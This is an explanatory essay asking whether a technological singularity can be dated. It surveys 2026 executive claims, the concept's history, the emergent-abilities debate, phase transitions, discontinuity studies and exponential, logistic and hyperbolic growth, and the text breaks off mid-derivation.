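# Can a technological singularity be dated? Continuity, discontinuity and the search for a threshold

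## What it would mean to date a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a proposed transition, usually driven by machine intelligence, after which technological change is so fast or so strange that earlier models of the world fail. The idea goes back to the 1950s. For most of its history, people treated the singularity as a future event, and those who predicted a year usually chose one decades away. In 2026 the heads of several large technology companies began to describe it as happening now, and one company gave a specific date for it.

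### The claims of 2026

Elon Musk was early to declare the singularity. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), a survey of such statements for Fortune, quotes him saying in January that "we have entered the singularity". By the start of February, according to *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026), he was calling Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the beginning of the singularity. On July 22 he posted "We are in the Singularity".

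Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was more ambiguous. He closed Google's developer conference on May 19 by saying "we're at the foothills of the singularity", which suggests that the singularity is still ahead. But a few hours later he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that in his interpretation the word "means the era that we're in".

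Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, followed on July 25. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the podcast Relentless. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he then said, "This is the moment." His June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", had already put humanity past the event horizon (the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return). The technology site Tom's Hardware pointed out the overlap. If humanity had already passed the horizon in 2025, it is unclear what happened at "the moment" in 2026.

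The most exact claim came from Stripe, a payments company. Patrick Collison, its chief executive, told a conference audience in late April that the previous day had been "day 119 of the singularity" (Stripe, *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*). In an August 19 letter to investors, Stripe's founders wrote, "We decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity", because they had seen "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as the rate at which people start new firms (Stripe, 2026). Stripe told Kahn that incorporations through Atlas, its service for setting up Delaware companies, had more than doubled, and that new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year, its biggest rise ever.

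Unlike Musk's and Altman's claims, this one names a variable, but the figures do not support such an exact date. Comparing one year with the year before can show that something changed, but not that it changed on 1 January. Stripe's customers are also an unusual group, as the letter acknowledges, because innovative businesses are likelier to choose Stripe. Nor does every count of new firms show an upturn. Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of US Census data in which one-person firms rose 20% after 2025 while the formation of larger ones stayed roughly flat.

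Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun this year. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

The best-known reply came in late July from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he complained that none of the executives had defined the term, and he tried several definitions himself. He argued that technology has not passed beyond human control, since people can still switch it off, and that humans have plainly not merged with computers. He also considered whether AI matches or beats the best humans at everything. Of ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, he counted at most two that AI could do. That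 count is now the most dated part of his reply, because it predates October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on more than 370 open problems in mathematics. His complaint about definitions has held up better. Stripe has since offered a criterion based on company formation, and Clark takes the singularity to be the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that people struggle to match, but there is no reason to expect these criteria to yield the same date.

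Other critics held that a singularity requires a particular mechanism. Academics quoted in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answered no, because AI cannot yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter. In Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, replied, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted in the same article that even Altman believed the threshold had been met, since a month earlier Altman had said that AI might be doing a large share of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

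### Where the idea came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no ordinary value, for instance because it goes to infinity. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) applied the word to history in *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend. He recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, and it does not refer to thinking machines or give a year.

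In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

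Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the term "singularity" with machine intelligence. He thought von Neumann had still had normal progress in mind, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Because AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for about thirty years, he gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

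The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the merging of humans and computers around 2045. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his definition of the singularity as a "future period" of very rapid change, and the beginning and end of such a period may be far apart. Quiroz-Gutierrez therefore slightly overstates the difference when contrasting Kurzweil's "unmistakable break" with Altman's gradual version.

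### Three meanings and their dates

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted discussions of the singularity into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The forum LessWrong links these to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. Acceleration alone picks out no particular time, so dating a singularity in the first sense requires a stricter definition, the point at which a growth equation gives an infinite value. The singularity then has three meanings, each with its own kind of date.

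If an equation reaches infinity, anyone can use its parameters to calculate when, even to the day, but that precision is a property of the equation. In a well-known model from 1960, world population becomes infinite by 2026. Such a date marks a time by which the model must have stopped being true.

If a singularity is defined as a limit to prediction, its date depends on who is predicting and what they are trying to predict. Someone forecasting chip prices may reach that limit at a very different time from someone forecasting the fate of humanity. The limit may also move as the years pass, so a forecaster in 2026 might place it in a different year than one in 1993 did.

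The start of self-accelerating machine intelligence is supposed to be an event in the world, whether or not anybody predicts it. It is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which then speed it up further. Shivam calls this a threshold that can in principle be checked, since a system is either doing it or not. But it seems to come in degrees, since Altman wrote in 2025 of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. It may also have several starts. The research group Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, through AI software, chip technology and chip production. Better software alone might be enough for an intelligence explosion. If not, AI might have to improve chip technology too, or also take over chip production, which would have the longest delays because it requires building new factories.

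Much of the talk in 2026 was not about this third meaning. Axios noted in August that the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, because people still chose the research goals and checked the results. Nat Friedman, an investor who works on AI at Meta, told the Collisons that we are in the "slow part" of the singularity, before self-improvement arrives. So he thinks the singularity has begun, even though the event that Good described has not yet happened.

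Even people who agreed on when a singularity began could date it differently, because some might date it by its end. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) lists some proposals for how capable a machine would have to be by then. One requires general intelligence two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, and another requires a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad calculates that if machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Two historians who agreed on every fact about those twenty years could therefore give dates two decades apart, if one chose the start and the other the end.

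Thorstad doubts that the explosion will come. The hypothesis requires very fast growth to continue over many orders of magnitude, but many quantities grow fast for a while and then level off. Good ideas also tend to become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and the industry kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of hardware capacity, only by using far more labour and money. Thorstad's argument is about human-driven research so far, and the dispute is over whether it also applies to research that AI does for itself.

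Whether a singularity will happen is a separate question from whether it could be dated. The first human landing on Mars may never happen, but if it did, it would have a clear date. Nobody can name the day on which childhood ends, even though it ends for everyone who lives long enough.

### Forecasting, detecting and dating afterwards

People who put a date on a singularity may be doing any of three things, each of which requires different evidence.

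A forecast is useful only if it describes what would count as the event, so that others can later judge whether it was right. Good's forecast did this, and it was wrong, since the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. The period Vinge gave has not yet ended. One common way to arrive at 2045 is to extrapolate the computing power that $1,000 will buy until it matches that of all human brains combined. Transpolitica objects that software does not follow the hardware curve and that a single breakthrough can change the timing, and recommends giving a probability for each date instead of a single year. People continue to make forecasts even though some think the event has already happened. In November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts who thought superintelligent AI might come as soon as the following year.

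Detecting a transition means saying that it is under way now, using only the data up to now. Musk, Altman and Stripe were all doing this. False alarms are easy to raise, as the neuroscientist Anil Seth explains in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. From any point on an exponential curve, the curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind, so feeling that we are at a critical point is no evidence that we are. Detection needs a sign that ordinary fast growth would not produce. Tom's Hardware proposed a candidate in July: in an intelligence explosion, capability per unit of computing should climb steeply, whereas OpenAI's figures showed the cost of a unit of capability rising. One company's costs at one time are weak evidence, but this is the right sort of test. Observers could also notice a transition late or not at all, which the philosopher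 Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares to drifting into a black hole.

Historians date events afterwards, using later records that may show an earlier detection was wrong. If the surge in new firms fades in 2027, Stripe's January 1 will look like the start of a blip. If the surge continues, someone may still find a better, earlier starting date. Seth thinks only hindsight could identify a singularity. Hassabis's remark about foothills also refers to hindsight. In *AI Radar #27*, Against Moloch quotes his full sentence, which begins "When we look back at this time". Hassabis was forecasting what people will say when they date it afterwards.

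### The puzzle

All three activities take for granted that there is a date to find. A short argument suggests that there is not.

1. To date a transition is to name a time before which it had not happened and after which it had.
2. A continuous process offers no such time.
3. Technological change is continuous.
4. So the transition has no date.
5. Yet before and after differ in kind.

The first three claims lead to the fourth, so anyone who wants to maintain that a singularity has a date must reject or amend one of those three. The fifth claim makes the conclusion uncomfortable, because if the world after a transition differs in kind from the world before it, one would expect something in between to separate them. The derivation does not use the fifth claim.

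Historians have practical reasons to resist (1). They date the Industrial Revolution without supposing that it happened overnight, and some of the turning points they name became turning points only because of what followed. Philosophers who study vague words such as "heap" question both (1) and (2) by asking whether a boundary has to be sharp. The mathematics of growth gives another reason to doubt (2), since a smooth curve may still contain times that stand out. People who see the singularity as a limit to prediction can challenge (5) by asking whether the difference in kind lies in the world or in what people could foresee.

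AI forecasters dispute the remaining premise, (3), when they argue over whether take-off will be gradual or sudden. Take-off is the passage from the old pace of growth or AI capability to a much faster one. Researchers who look for breaks in the record of AI progress are testing the same premise against data. But (3) is incomplete because it leaves open which quantity is supposed to change continuously, and over what span of time.

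## How one change can be both continuous and discontinuous

In mathematics, a quantity is continuous at a moment if you can keep it as close as you like to its value at that moment by looking only at times close enough. Formally, a function f is continuous at time t if for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a span δ > 0 such that |f(s) − f(t)| < ε whenever |s − t| < δ. The definition doesn't limit how fast a quantity can change, so a quantity may rise a millionfold in a second and still be continuous, as long as it passes through all the values in between.

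The strict definition of continuity settles very little about technology. Anything counted in whole numbers, such as firms or ships, is discontinuous every time the count goes up by one. And no set of measurements can prove that a quantity jumped, because one can always draw a continuous curve through finitely many points. People who argue about whether progress is continuous usually mean something looser. The invented series below show some of the shapes they may have in mind.

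| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Jump | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 38 | 40 | 42 |
| Kink | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 26 | 36 | 46 |
| Steep but smooth | 10.0 | 10.3 | 11.9 | 20.8 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 49.7 |

A jump is a sudden change in level. The series in the second row grows by 2 a year but gains an extra 20 at some moment between years 3 and 4. A kink is a sudden change in the rate of growth with no jump in level, here from 2 to 10 a year. The bottom row follows an S-shaped curve with no break, although about three quarters of its rise falls within two years.

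Annual figures alone cannot distinguish a jump from a steep rise, but quarterly figures between years 3 and 4 might. The steep series would be 20.8, 25.1, 30.0, 34.9 and 39.2, while the jump series might be 16, 16.5, 17, 37.5 and 38. With more frequent measurements, a steep rise is spread over several intervals, but a true jump still falls within one, however short the intervals are.

The kink is continuous in its level, which passes through every intermediate value, and discontinuous in its growth rate, which jumps from 2 to 10. Two people looking at that row could disagree about whether the change was sudden because one is thinking of the level and the other of the rate. They contradict each other only if they mean the same variable over the same time scale and judge it against the same baseline, which is the earlier trend with its assumed shape.

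### The variable

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a machine does each step correctly with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. If the mistakes are independent, the machine completes the task with probability p¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Average mistakes per attempt | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

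When the score for individual steps rises from 95 to 99 to 99.9 out of 100, the result for whole tasks goes from almost certain failure to likely success. The success rate is p¹⁰⁰, where p is the chance of getting each step right. This is a continuous function of p, so it never jumps in the strict sense, but it is very steep near p = 1. At p = 0.95, an extra tenth of a percentage point of reliability raises the success rate by less than a tenth of a point. At p = 0.99, the same improvement raises it by almost four points.

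Where the steep region lies depends on the length of the task. A machine has even odds of finishing ten steps at p = 0.933, a hundred steps at p = 0.993 and a thousand at p = 0.9993. Suppose its per-step error rate starts at 5% and halves every year. At the start, it already finishes the ten-step task more often than not. It reaches even odds on the hundred-step task after just under three years, and on the thousand-step task after a little over six. The date at which the machine seems competent therefore depends partly on the task chosen to test it. The improvement on each task is also gradual. On the hundred-step task, for example, the success rate rises from 0.6% at the start to 8%, 28%, 53%, 73% and 86% over the next five years.

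### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic was central to a dispute about language models in the early 2020s. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays close to random guessing until models reach some threshold size, then rises well above chance. On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero until they had 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion.

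The horizontal axis of these graphs showed model size or training computation, not time. A sharp rise along that axis becomes a sudden event in time only if developers move quickly through the sizes where it happens, or skip them. Developers sometimes skipped a wide range of sizes. Of the four GPT-3 models that researchers could query in early 2023, the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

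Wei and colleagues themselves noted that if a long answer counts only when every character matches, small improvements can build up unseen and then look like a sudden jump. For six of the tasks, they also checked a smoother measure, based on the probability that a model gave to the right answer, and found that it was already improving at model sizes where the test scores had not moved. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because simple classification tasks also showed sudden jumps.

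In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the sharpness came mainly from the scoring. As in the hundred-step task, small gains at each step compound. If a model gets each token (a word or fragment of text) right with a probability that rises smoothly with size, its chance of getting a whole answer of L tokens right is roughly that probability to the power L. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Performance on the longer sums rose sharply with size when they scored whole answers, but the same outputs improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens needed correcting. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had marked as emergent appeared under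 two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues also made "emergent" abilities appear in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable metric.

A smoother score is not necessarily better. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If a model answers 2724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

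Later experiments found sharp changes that remain even under scores that give partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models at many points during training on two multiple-choice exams. They scored the models by accuracy, by the probability assigned to the correct option, and by squared error. All three measures began to improve only after the model's average error in predicting text fell below a threshold.

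Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offered a way for both camps to be partly right. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting state and the order of its training examples, and tested them on adding numbers longer than any in their training. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, because a model had either learned the general method or had not. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high once successes outnumbered failures. The clusters remained when error was measured on a continuous scale. A developer who trained one model at each size could therefore see a jump even though the odds of success were changing smoothly. The possibility of success did appear suddenly, since no model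 with fewer than three layers succeeded.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct look at what happens inside a model during a leap in ability. The researchers followed small language models through training and asked them, for example, to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right next token stayed tiny, then shot up between one saved copy of the model and the next. This happened at different times for different random seeds, and earlier on average in larger models. It coincided with the model learning certain attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When the researchers transplanted those patterns into the previous saved copy, most of the ability appeared there too, which identified the patterns as a cause of the change. But for most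 of training, the saved copies were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps. The change took less than 1% of the training, but more frequent copies might show a steep slope instead of a jump.

Sharp transitions tend to disappear when large numbers of models are analyzed together. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of two collections of publicly ranked models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. Performance did not show the sharp transition of the 2022 graphs on any of the twelve tests. Since the collections mixed models of many designs, each design could have had a sharp transition at a different size that was not visible in the average.

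Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a scoring rule can create a sharp rise, and it probably created many of those on the 2022 list, but the later work makes it hard to believe that it created all of them. Even where it did, which score to use depends on what one wants to know. A customer who needs a sum to be correct can't use an answer with one wrong digit, so the sharp rise in fully correct answers is what matters to them. A forecaster would do better to watch the errors per token, which start to fall long before fully correct answers become common.

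### The time scale

How abrupt a change looks also depends on how far apart the measurements are. Palaeontologists have long faced this problem, because new species often appear in one layer of rock with no intermediate forms in the layer below. In 1972 Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed an explanation called punctuated equilibrium, in which species change little for most of their existence and most evolution happens in comparatively short episodes when a small population splits off from the rest.

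"Short" here means short on a geological timescale. Suppose such an episode takes 50,000 years in an animal that breeds at the age of five. That is 10,000 generations, and a naturalist watching any one of them would see offspring that looked just like their parents. But if 50,000 years of sediment end up as a single thin bed of rock, the whole episode falls between one fossil and the next. If the new species then survives for five million years, the episode lasted 1% as long. A biologist can therefore call the change gradual, and a geologist can call it instantaneous, while they agree on every fact about it.

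A change looks like a jump in any record whose readings are further apart in time than the change lasted. A ten-year take-off would seem slow to a company that plans by the quarter, but an archaeologist in the distant future might be unable to tell it from a sudden one. Neither would be mistaken, though the company might debate which month the take-off began, while the archaeologist could date it only to a layer of soil.

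### Boiling water

Whether boiling looks sudden or gradual depends on which quantities one plots. A litre of water at 20°C on a two-kilowatt ring will, ignoring heat losses, boil in just under three minutes. The temperature then stops rising, which puts a kink in its graph against time that anyone with a thermometer and a watch can date to within several seconds. Turning the whole litre into steam takes about another nineteen minutes, during which the amount of liquid falls steadily. If density is plotted against temperature instead, it appears to jump at the boiling point, falling more than a thousandfold with no values in between.

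According to the standard theory, even the jump is mathematically continuous in any finite object. Physicists define a phase transition, such as boiling or freezing, as a singularity in the free energy, a quantity from which they can derive density, magnetization and much else. Leo Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains why no finite object can have such a singularity. The free energy is F = −T log Z, where T is the temperature in units of energy and Z is the sum of e^(−H/T) over all possible arrangements of the system, each with its own energy H. If the number of arrangements is finite, Z is a finite sum of smooth, positive terms, so Z and its logarithm are both smooth, and F can have a singularity only if the sum is infinite.

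Kadanoff illustrates this with a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, in an external field that slowly reverses. In a small grid, the overall magnetization changes gradually. The larger the grid, the steeper the change, until "the casual observer might say that it has occurred suddenly". In 1937, physicists at a meeting in memory of Johannes van der Waals could not agree on whether the formula for Z could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

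A pan of water boils even though it is finite. Kadanoff concludes that phase transitions in the strict sense are products of the imagination, which extends the behaviour of large bodies to infinity. Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, agree that the strict singularity exists only in the infinite limit, but hold that finite systems show a weaker, still vivid change, which is the physically real one. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, test whether a large system has what they call an "incipient singularity" by comparing systems of increasing size and checking whether their behaviour converges on that of the infinite system. For ordinary objects, with around 10²³ constituents, the difference from a true singularity can be too small to matter in practice.

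*How many is different?*, a 2013 note on the ideal Bose gas, challenges the premise by describing a finite quantum gas that shows a true mathematical singularity, resembling boiling, if it is held at constant pressure and has at least 7,616 particles. But the boiling of a pan of water can be timed either way. Even if the density changes continuously, it does so over a range of temperature too narrow for any thermometer to resolve. The puzzle's second premise, that a continuous process offers no moment to separate before from after, therefore fails for boiling if a date accurate to within a few seconds is good enough.

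### The baseline

Technological progress seldom changes as cleanly as water does when it boils, so researchers have to decide how far above the earlier trend a new result must be to count as a discontinuity. The most extensive attempt is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) by AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies how AI may develop. The investigation defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measures it by how many years ahead of the earlier trend the progress came.

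The researchers collected around ninety suggestions of abrupt technological change, picked out those for which they could find data, and chose one or more metrics for each. At every data point they then decided what the trend had been so far and calculated its rate. In their own example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Since five years have actually passed, the invention is 95 years early:

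(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95 years.

Because of the subtraction, a metric that stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once has a discontinuity of zero. For an exponential trend, the researchers compare rates of growth instead of fixed amounts. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data are very clearly something else, and starts a new trend when growth seems to have moved into a faster mode.

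The answer depends heavily on the old rate. If the metric in the example had been growing by 20 units a year, the same invention would have been only 5 years early, too little for AI Impacts to report. At 0.2 units a year, it would have been 995 years early. Some of the largest figures are due in large part to slow earlier progress. By this measure, the Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in record heights, largely because builders had barely improved on the tallest pyramid in more than four thousand years.

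AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 20 of them had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a hundred years. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons, produced discontinuities of more than a hundred years that the researchers also judged "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. Because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to have discontinuities, these numbers give at best a loose upper limit on how common discontinuities are in technology generally.

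Several of the cases change character when the baseline or the variable changes.

| Case | Measured by | Discontinuities of more than ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Navy ships of the line, 1637–1876 | Tonnage, linear or exponential baseline | Eleven |
| Royal Navy ships of the line, 1637–1876 | Tonnage, hyperbolic baseline | None |
| Land speed records | One linear trend | None |
| Land speed records | Several linear trends in turn | Four, of 12 to 25 years |
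| First nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | One, of about 7,000 years |
| First nuclear weapons | Cost-effectiveness | None that is clear |

A hyperbolic trend is one that accelerates towards infinity at a finite date. The growth of the navy's ships was unremarkable against such a trend. Even the *Great Eastern*, a giant passenger steamship of 1858, was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, though it was about 400 years ahead of an exponential one.

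A test designed to find jumps can miss a kink in the trend, as the land speed records show. Around the time of the first jet-propelled car, the record's annual increase went from 1.8 miles per hour to 164. But no single record was ten years ahead of the long-run average, because so many came in quick succession. Similarly, the clearest change after the invention of the printing press was in the growth rate of book production, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

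Whether nuclear weapons were a discontinuity depends on which variable is measured. They released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, but they were so expensive that they did not clearly give more explosive power for the money, although the evidence on costs is weak. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* offers a reason why value might change more smoothly than performance. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled at just over 500 metres per second, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. When they succeeded, buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so bullet speed would jump while value for money hardly changed.

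The group presents this as a theoretical argument with uncertain support, but its own data fit the argument fairly well. Of the 88 discontinuities it counted, 73 came from 16 trends in product features that are desirable but are not the product's whole purpose, such as the size of ships. Six trends that measured more directly how well a product did its job had only two discontinuities in total, though six trends are too few to prove much.

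### Is discontinuity a matter of choice?

These reversals invite the objection that discontinuity depends on the observer's choice of baseline and metric. One can draw a smooth curve through any set of data points, and none of them will be discontinuous against that baseline. Conversely, one can make any gradual process look abrupt by finding the right metric. For example, on the day a new model of scooter goes on sale, the number of such scooters in the world rises from zero, which amounts to infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts mentions the weekly deliveries of seltzer to one researcher's street, which presumably jumped when her household found the cheapest shop for it.

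Nobody needs to accept such choices, though. The researchers left out metrics that someone had constructed to contain a jump, and those that nobody cared about. Likewise, a baseline has to come from data that were available before the change. A curve that includes the atomic bomb can't show whether the bomb was surprising.

By that standard, nuclear weapons were a discontinuity in explosive energy per weight under any reasonable baseline, though the size of the discontinuity depends heavily on the baseline. In roughly the thousand years before 1945, the best explosives had gone from about half the strength of TNT to about twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as strong as TNT. If the old trend was exponential, strength had doubled every 500 years, and reaching the bomb would have taken eleven more doublings, or more than 5,000 years. If the trend was linear,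 the bomb came about three million years early.

The navy's ships are harder to judge. The hyperbola fits their growth well, and the discontinuities disappear when measured against it. But it also implies that ships would become infinitely large in the late 1860s. It actually took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. This is a reason to distrust the hyperbola as a forecast, but not as a description of the previous two centuries.

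So the objection holds for most of the cases, but not all. The researchers judged only 20 of their 88 discontinuities to be robust, and that judgement was subjective. The other 68 might well disappear under a different, equally sensible reading of the earlier trend. The puzzle's third premise, that technological change is continuous, is false for at least one variable people care about, the power of explosives. But one robust discontinuity does not show that everything connected with it changed abruptly.

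The transatlantic telegraph was undoubtedly a jump, but it is still open to debate when fast communication across the Atlantic began and for which messages. Before the first cable in 1858, a message took more than a week to cross the ocean by ship. The cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, and AI Impacts puts it 2,085 years ahead of the trend for short messages. At that speed, though, anything longer than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by sea. The cable also failed after about a month, and the next working cable came in 1866, itself a discontinuity of 1,335 years. A historian could date the start of fast transatlantic communication to either year, although news went by ship again for most of the time between them.

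## Which growth curves contain a date

Most forecasts of a singularity rest on smooth curves with no jump to date, so any date has to come from the shape of the curve. That shape depends on how the growth rate, the percentage by which a quantity grows each year, changes as the quantity gets larger. In exponential growth the rate stays the same. In logistic growth it falls towards zero as the quantity approaches a ceiling, and in hyperbolic growth it rises in proportion to the quantity.

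### Exponential growth

A quantity that starts at x₀ and grows at a constant rate g follows x(t) = x₀e^(gt). After another s years,

x(t + s) = e^(gs) · x(t).

The right-hand side is the original curve multiplied by a constant. Moving along an exponential therefore has the same effect as relabelling its vertical axis, and points on the curve differ only in height.

People often see a "knee" in an exponential curve, where slow growth seems to turn into fast growth, but its position depends on the axes. If a quantity doubles every year and the chart runs from year 0 to year 10, the knee seems to come at around year 7. If the chart runs to year 20, the knee seems to come at around year 17, and the value for year 10 is only a thousandth of the chart's height. An exponential that reaches the top of a chart at the right-hand edge passes a tenth of the height 3.3 doublings earlier, wherever that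 edge is.

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer with a blog called The Technium, based an argument on this in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which he wrote around 2006 and later reposted. He uses a set of charts by Philip Winston, the first of which shows a curve that becomes almost vertical 30 years from now. When Winston extends the chart by ten years, the steep part flattens out and a new steep part appears at the new edge. Kelly concludes that a singularity will seem near to anyone at any point on an exponential, and that the idea is therefore meaningless. (He also thinks that people cannot perceive a transition from within, but that claim does not depend on the curve.)

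The argument that extending the chart flattens the curve is correct for exponentials but fails for hyperbolas, which go to infinity at a fixed date that the chart can't be extended past. A logarithmic vertical axis, on which each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor, shows the difference. An exponential becomes a straight line, while a hyperbola still bends upwards and becomes vertical at the same date.

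Kelly's other chart is Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity", which plots major events in history on two logarithmic axes. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows the time until the next one. The points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil's line stopped about 30 years before the present, and when the writer Kevin Drum extended it, the singularity appeared to be happening now. Kelly says that any log-log graph will show a singularity at the present, and that Benjamin Franklin would have found the same thing in 1800.

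The first claim is true only of graphs that measure time backwards from the present. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the present lies infinitely far along it, and a line heading that way seems to converge on today. But Franklin's chart would not have looked the same. Suppose major events occurred 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years before 2000, and so on. For an observer in 2000, the gap after each event is 50% of the event's age, which gives a straight line. For an observer in 1800, the first three events are 1,400, 600 and 200 years old, and the gaps after them are 57%, 67% and 100% of their ages, so the line bends. The charts would match only if each observer made a new list with more events from their own recent past. People may well make such lists that way, but then the error comes from the list rather than the mathematics of growth.

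An exponential can still produce a date if someone supplies a threshold from outside the curve. Kurzweil's 2045 is such a date because it depends on when computers will match a certain amount of human brainpower. Kelly, who puts Kurzweil's date at about 2040, calls the underlying comparison of neurons with transistors very crude. If computing power doubles every one to two years, a tenfold error in the estimate for the brain moves the date by three to seven years. Setting the threshold at all human brains instead of one raises it by a factor of about eight billion, or 33 doublings, which would delay the date by 33 to 66 years.

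### Logistic growth

The logistic equation is dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate when x is very small. Its solution is the S-shaped curve x(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))). At time m, x reaches half the ceiling and its yearly increase peaks. Stretching the axes does not change when this inflection occurs, so a logistic curve contains a date. The date applies only to growth in absolute terms, because the percentage growth rate falls from the start.

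The date is hard to estimate before it arrives because the curve is almost exponential far below the ceiling. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection one doubling time later barely changes the early part. The two logistic curves below both start out doubling every year.

| Year | 0 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 1,000, inflection in year 10 | 0.98 | 30.3 | 111 | 500 | 889 |
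| Ceiling 8,000, inflection in year 13 | 0.98 | 31.1 | 123 | 889 | 4,000 |

In year 5 the curves differ by less than 3%, although one has a ceiling eight times as high as the other. If the measurements have errors of 5%, a forecaster in year 5 probably can't tell which curve the data follow. By year 10 the curves are easy to tell apart, but one of them has already reached its inflection point.

### Hyperbolic growth

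The simplest equation that reaches infinity in a finite time is dx/dt = ax². Its growth rate is ax, so when the quantity doubles, the growth rate doubles too. To solve the equation, divide both sides by x² and integrate:

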